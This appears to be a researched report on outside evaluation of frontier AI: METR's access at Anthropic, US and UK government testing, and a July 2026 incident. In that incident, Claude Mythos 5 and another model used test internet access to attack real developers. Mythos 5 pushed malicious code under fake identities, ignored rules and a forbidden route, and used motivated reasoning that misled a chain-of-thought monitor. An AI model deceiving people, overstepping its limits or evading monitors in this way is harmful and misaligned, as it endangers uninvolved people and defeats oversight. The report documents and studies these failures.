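METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the first review, in October 2025, METR read an unredacted report and obtained further evidence from Anthropic. METR (2025) judged that the company's redactions in the public version were justified on balance.

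In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In a later review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

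Anthropic then widened METR's access, announcing on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. The team has six members (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). They have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

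Even preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents, but the search had left some transcripts out. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found the missing ones, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might have overlooked it for longer if it had not been preparing transcripts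 for METR.

### The October review of misalignment risk

METR's October review covered the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model doing important work would pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. If these arguments failed, it expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes.

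Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without the new access. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

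This agreement is uncomfortable because it relies on limited capabilities, a protection that disappears as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples left out of the public version. Readers could learn that these examples existed and suggested weaker monitoring, but could not judge them.

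### The November assessment of research speed

In its other, much larger project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers and governments have less time to deal with its dangers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

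Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

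Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the causes simply add up, a doubling of speed would include an increase of about 0.8 times the old rate from AI and 0.2 times from everything else. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

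On the same day, METR published a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about what Anthropic had told the public on this subject in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that a higher figure was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been literally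 true, but outsiders needed the private version to see how close it was to being false.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its reports, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current models. METR's reports may have influenced the timing, but the filing does not show that they did.

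### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

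| | October review of misalignment risk | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

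Anthropic removed more when it had less control over the text, probably because METR had more to reveal. A brief review of one document can cover its arguments without exposing many secrets, but a study of how a company trains its models depends on facts that competitors would want. Deeper access may therefore lead to better conclusions that are harder for readers to check.

The published benchmark analysis lets readers see how far the main estimate depends on METR's choices. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The steady acceleration appears once Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run, are included. METR also reported no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic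 redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers must take that conclusion almost entirely on trust.

Readers have some reasons to trust METR's findings. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so the company could not quietly delete evidence and leave readers thinking they had seen all of it. However, these disclosures do not let anyone discover a mistake in METR's reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

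Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard to assess. Publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the whole industry more dangerous, and it could also make Anthropic lose its lead. Only Anthropic and METR know whether a particular passage was too dangerous to publish or just commercially valuable.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a more basic objection in September. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can certify private accounts because they agree on the rules, but AI evaluators have no such rules yet and can hardly develop them if the evidence behind each judgment stays secret.

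A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without making the secrets public. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but one of them would have to study the same evidence to give a second opinion on research speed. Legislators could also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than the company make the final decision about access.

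OpenAI has begun a similar programme. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of this. METR now has agreements with both companies, so it can apply what it learns about evaluation at one to its work at the other, as long as it does not share either company's secrets with the other.

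## US government testing agreements and the US consortium

The US agency NIST runs a testing centre, US CAISI, that signs agreements with one AI company at a time, and also convenes a large consortium. The agreements have led to dozens of tests, many of them on unreleased models. The consortium started with about 200 organisations in February 2024 and grew to more than 280, but there is very little public record of its work.

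### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2024

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart, so a third organisation was involved from the start.

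These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Either company could withhold a model or release it before the testers finished. NIST announced no minimum testing period, no duty to act on the institute's advice and no rule about which findings the public would see.

### The joint test of o1

The American and British institutes tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in late 2024. They shared their findings with the company before it released the model on 5 December, and published them on 18 December. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say only that they had access for a "limited period".

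Staff spent some of that time making the tests work. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. They tried it on a small set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults in the set-up, and adjusted the prompts and the surrounding software. Then they ran the full tests, fixed more problems and ran them all again. Without these fixes, they might have mistaken a formatting error for a lack of ability.

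The tests covered cyber-attacks, biology, and software and AI development. In many of them o1 worked as an agent, choosing one step at a time and seeing the result before choosing the next. For comparison, the institutes used four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other US agencies helped with the American tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives these main scores:

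| Test | Run by | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, except that it could solve some cryptography challenges they could not. In the American cyber test, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Only o1 solved three of the cryptography challenges, one on all ten attempts, another on three and the last on one. None of the five models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

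With only 40 challenges, luck could account for some of o1's lead. The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error. For a model that solves a share p of N challenges, it is

√(p(1 − p) / (N − 1))

With p = 0.45 and N = 40, this gives about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point lead looks weak on its own. Comparing the models one challenge at a time is more informative, because they all faced the same challenges. o1 solved 18 of the 40, including all 14 that the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved. If the two models had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of the other four, o1 would have solved all four about once in 16 times. This is modest evidence that o1 was better at these challenges.

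The American results suggested that o1 was the stronger hacker, but the British cyber test suggested it was the weaker. The British test had 47 tasks, 32 of them private, so models were less likely to have seen those in training. On tasks suited to someone with one to three years' professional experience, o1 did worse than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the difference was within the margin of error. (One summary in the technical report gives o1 46% on these tasks, but the detailed results and NIST's own summary both give 36%.) Having a second evaluator with its own tests was useful here because it showed how far the ranking depended on the choice of tasks.

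In biology, the American institute found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions. Without extra software, o1 scored below human experts in every area except reading tables. The British institute did not publish its biology findings, so outsiders could not compare the two institutes' results on this more sensitive subject.

US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the results as a sign that o1 was safe or suitable for release. They had measured what the model could do, and the model they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. UK AISI's tests included only two cyber tasks at expert level and none at the level of state hackers.

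NIST did not report that OpenAI changed anything because of the findings. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI mentioned that the two institutes had tested the model but left out their results. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the scores are only of historical interest.

### Helping companies fix their safeguards

In 2025 the government testers also began helping companies fix the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. The testers found and reported two new security flaws, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day. British testers looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, then tested the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them. The two teams met about once a week for several months.

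OpenAI concluded that continuing work like this can go deeper and be more valuable than a single test before release. The work at least led to definite changes in a product, while the published account of the o1 test shows none. But the details come mainly from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing its flaws as solved. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms in three paragraphs that US CAISI found security problems at both companies, then refers readers to the companies' blog posts. A similar notice from the British AI Security Institute, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, adds that the work is also meant to help governments understand the risks of AI.

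### More agreements and fewer public reports

On 5 May 2026, US CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part.

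Five companies now deal with US CAISI and do not have to deal with each other, so US CAISI is like the central body in the earlier calculation. It can reuse a testing method at several companies, and no company has to show its model to a rival. But the companies learn less from each other this way, unless US CAISI publishes its methods or passes them on.

Microsoft's agreement covers joint research as well as testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also announces a separate agreement with UK AISI, describes tests designed to provoke unexpected behaviour, misuse or failure in a system. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows so that other testers can repeat such tests and get consistent results. Other developers could use these too, but Microsoft promised only to "share what we learn", not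 to release the datasets.

About a month later, the administration reportedly ordered US CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The order concerned publication, so testing could continue.

In June President Trump also signed an executive order that gave national security agencies a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that these agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model does well enough, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. A fixed period could improve on the unspecified time the institutes had with o1,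 though participation is still voluntary.

The director of the NSA sets the standard for this test and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes giving the checking to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This would bring universities into the work without making the test public, but it would take extra time.

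The public knows little about how the test works. When the White House finalised it in August, an official gave no details of how the government would measure or report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The administration had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

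US CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could change or play down findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

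### The consortium

NIST invited organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and received over 600 letters of interest. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, products, data or models. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members. METR also joined, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the consortium in a statement that NIST published at the launch.

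The consortium's original plan covered nine areas, including tests for harmful capabilities, places to run those tests, ways to authenticate digital content, and the skills AI workers need. NIST promises "open and transparent" work on its page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, but the page lists no finished guidelines, benchmarks or tools. The only event it describes is the members' first in-person meeting, at the University of Maryland in December 2024, ten months after the launch.

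FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may have done useful work in private or influenced guidance that NIST published under its own name, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did, and cannot use any work that was kept private.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and asked for new members. The group will continue some of its earlier work, but its aims now include promoting the adoption of AI and the use of American technology. NIST has set up six task groups:

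- One writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that private standards bodies can then develop.
- Another prepares tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- A group on evaluation methods looks for gaps in the science.
- With IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, a fourth group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and other weaknesses of language models.
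- A documentation group designs standard templates for describing models, datasets and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares ways of testing for those dangers.

NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to continue. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name every employee who takes part, even informally, and new participants must wait until NIST completes the paperwork. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has written, though they may repost NIST's own announcements. They must clear opinion articles with NIST. These rules cover what members say about the consortium and do not necessarily stop them from publishing their own research, but they make it harder for a dissatisfied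 member to explain what is going wrong.

### Why the agreements produced more

The number of members probably caused some delay, since naming 280 organisations in a legal agreement takes much more work than naming one company. But members sign with NIST, not with each other, and a task group can be much smaller than the whole consortium. Even the o1 test involved OpenAI, two institutes and experts from four other US agencies. They had one model to test and an approaching release date, while the consortium had nine broad subjects and no product launch to set a deadline.

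Limited access to models explains why the consortium has published nothing like the o1 report. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are in the consortium and have signed testing agreements, but there is no sign that they have shown unreleased models to the other members, which include their competitors. Critics of large groups would expect companies to behave this way. But writing a template for describing a dataset does not require an unreleased model, so limited access is a poor excuse for the consortium's small output in those other areas.

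Changes in US policy explain the later events better. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and moved both the centre and the consortium away from "safety". The consortium fell quiet until its relaunch in 2026, and soon afterwards the centre was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. The testing agreements were exposed to these changes even though each company had only one partner, because that partner was the government. But policy cannot explain the consortium's first 11 months, when the Biden administration supported it and the institute published its o1 report.

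The difference is also smaller if output means only what outsiders can use. US CAISI has done far more testing than the consortium has visibly done, but the public can read only some of the results. Scale AI did publish DualChem after the reported order, so a company partner may still be able to release joint work when the government does not publish its own reports.

The relaunched consortium is a partial test of these explanations, because its membership is still open but its tasks are narrower. If its groups publish good draft standards, size probably did not hold the first version back. If they publish nothing, the reason could be size, the restrictions on members or the government's reluctance to publish.

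## The British institute's tests and the July 2026 incident

UK AISI, which tested o1 alongside its American counterpart, also makes agreements with one company at a time. But it publishes many of its findings, including a detailed account of a July 2026 test in which an AI model attacked people who were not involved in the test.

### Research with Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The institute has tested Google DeepMind's models since November 2023. A December 2025 memorandum extended this work to joint research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) promises the institute access to the company's private models, data and ideas. The partners will study how to monitor a model's chain of thought, how a model might harm people's wellbeing while correctly following instructions, and how AI could affect the labour market. They plan joint publications,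 but the announcement includes no dates or explanation of who decides what to publish.

Microsoft's 2026 agreement covers tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is only a few sentences long and mentions neither access to models nor planned publications. Both announcements describe intentions, so they are weak evidence of what working closely with a company achieves, while the July test is documented much more fully.

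### What happened in the test

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped the test within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that colleagues had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents attempt hacking challenges. They had run seven models a total of 122 times, asking each to find a protected piece of data.

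The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Both practices were common among evaluators.

In ten runs, an agent used its internet access against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, about 21% of its 43 runs. The tenth was GPT-5.6 Sol's, about 3% of its 35 runs.

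Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the exercise was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It tried to plant malicious code in a project there for the machine to download. The project belonged to real developers with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted the code, wrote to the maintainers posing as a human user, and invented a second person to vouch for the change. An outside developer examined other code it had uploaded and warned the maintainers, who never accepted the change. Mythos 5 was still pressing them when it ran out of tokens. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

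Some of the instructions mistakenly put part of the simulated network off limits even though the intended solution ran through it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these instructions. An impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules, but this does not fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

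### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations into whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Each organisation replayed the run without a real internet connection, using another AI system to simulate the results of the model's actions.

On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used the institute's record of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and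 the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but a direct order clearly worked better than evidence alone. Orders are not reliable either, since the model had often tried the forbidden route in July.

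When Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, a similar warning made almost no difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from this stage, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

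Momentum would also explain why the institute's edits had so little effect, since the researchers made them when the attack was well advanced. But the edits also differed from Anthropic's early ones, which changed the model's own reasoning. The institute added facts that Mythos 5 had to interpret, and the model interpreted facts badly.

For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers use such assistants too. An observation should change the odds that the maintainer is simulated only if it is more likely in one case than in the other:

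odds after = odds before × P(observation if simulated) / P(observation if real)

If the file is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

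This kind of reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and found that it would have missed the upload, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. UK AISI and Google DeepMind will have to deal with the same problem in their joint work on monitoring. Filters that look at actions may do better, and Anthropic believes the ones on its public models would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately.

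### Comparison with other models

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, the institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined why models sometimes refrained.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
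| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

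GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasons suggest that it might have tried if the task had been easier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely attempted it. But when the institute placed these three models in the middle of Mythos 5's original attack, all three often continued it, even when they acknowledged, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models in that experiment, only Opus 5.5 did not continue. Newer models may therefore be much less likely to start an attack than to continue one.

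Anthropic's results also favour its newer models. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. However, these models were working from a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, and might not have reached the same situation on their own.

### Where the two investigations differ

UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing. They disagree about why later Anthropic models did better. Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may be part of the reason. The institute points out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its simulated challenges. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

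To assess the software-library attack and three other incidents, Anthropic examined training data and the models' internal activity, which the institute could not access. It found no single root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This result supports Anthropic's explanation but does not rule out the institute's. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the information about training needed to settle the matter.

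The institute could compare rival companies' models, with their filters off and their full chains of thought visible. Anthropic would have had difficulty arranging this with OpenAI. The comparison showed that the problem affected more than one developer's models, which Anthropic could hardly have established by investigating alone.

UK AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, so their agreement on the basic facts is not fully independent confirmation. UK AISI is giving METR transcripts and access for a separate review. An outside view is useful because UK AISI was investigating a failure of its own test, and Anthropic was investigating a failure of its own model.

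### Responsibility for the harm

UK AISI designed the test and has admitted that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The runs had no purpose-built monitoring. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet.

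Anthropic trained the model and allowed the institute to run it without its usual filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and failures of operational security. The company also admits that its recent security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

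Each partner seems to have relied partly on the other. The institute had not thought it clearly needed to forbid deception or attacks over the internet, because the models had received alignment training. In the tests that led to its own three incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on an outside evaluator's set-up to contain its models. The filters were also off, so Mythos 5's targets had little protection except their own caution.

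Those targets had not agreed to take part. The attacks began on 25 July, three days before the institute noticed, and an outside developer warned the maintainers while the model was still active. UK AISI notified GitHub before publishing its first report on 4 August. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. The institute approached other affected parties itself.

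The Record reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. If the code had caused damage, the affected developers might have had to work out whether to claim against a British government body, an American company or both. A testing agreement can settle in advance how the partners would share the cost, but that is of little use to outsiders if nobody publishes the terms.

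### What changed afterwards

UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Bot Mutiny reports that the institute will run the tests offline until it has stronger controls. The institute is also building live monitoring and is checking that each task has a permitted solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

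Testing a model in simulation is safer but can produce weaker evidence. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation before its release (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But in the later eight-model comparison, its output correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do on the real internet.

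Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Evaluators should keep models offline by default, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is out of bounds and stop any run that breaks the rules. For example, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access, which may be untrue.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The pause in outside testing may be one reason. Cooperation continued, since the institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October comparison.

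OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

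Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. A simulated exercise that reaches real systems by mistake does not clearly belong to either category.

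## Two shared tools, the Inspect test framework and a nuclear-risk classifier

UK AISI tests models with Inspect, its own open-source software, which can run anything from a short quiz to a long task for an AI agent. The second tool, announced in August 2025, comes from a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. It depends on secret knowledge and has spread much less than Inspect, if at all.

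### One small test in Inspect

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds questions and their correct answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. Documentation from the UK AI Security Institute includes a test of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know or believe. An invented question of this kind might read: "Tom leaves his keys in a drawer and goes out. Ana moves them to a shelf. Where will Tom look first?" The dataset would hold this question and its correct answer, "the drawer".

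The solver in this test chains three standard steps. It prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, then has the model criticise that answer and try again. Suppose the model first answers "the shelf", then corrects this because Tom did not see Ana move the keys. Its final answer is "He will check the drawer, where he left them."

The simplest scorers compare text. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a page for engineering students, includes a short example that uses one called "match". This scorer could reject the answer about Tom because the wording differs from the target. The theory-of-mind test instead uses an AI model to check whether the answer and the target mean the same thing. Inspect repeats these steps for every question and calculates the share of correct answers.

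Inspect also saves a log of the prompts, answers and grades, so a second researcher can check whether the model or the grader made a mistake. OpenAI's researchers needed this kind of record in 2025, when they found that their grader had failed many reasonable answers from Claude. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a web-based viewer among Inspect's features.

### Who maintains Inspect and who uses it

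UK AISI wrote Inspect and maintains it at public expense. It released Inspect in early May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice. Outsiders can suggest changes. *AI Safety Institute's Inspect hello world example for AI*, a walk-through by a newcomer to evaluations, praises Inspect for removing repetitive code but questions how the scorer relates to the "plan", an early name for the chain of solvers. The newcomer also raised this question with the developers on GitHub.

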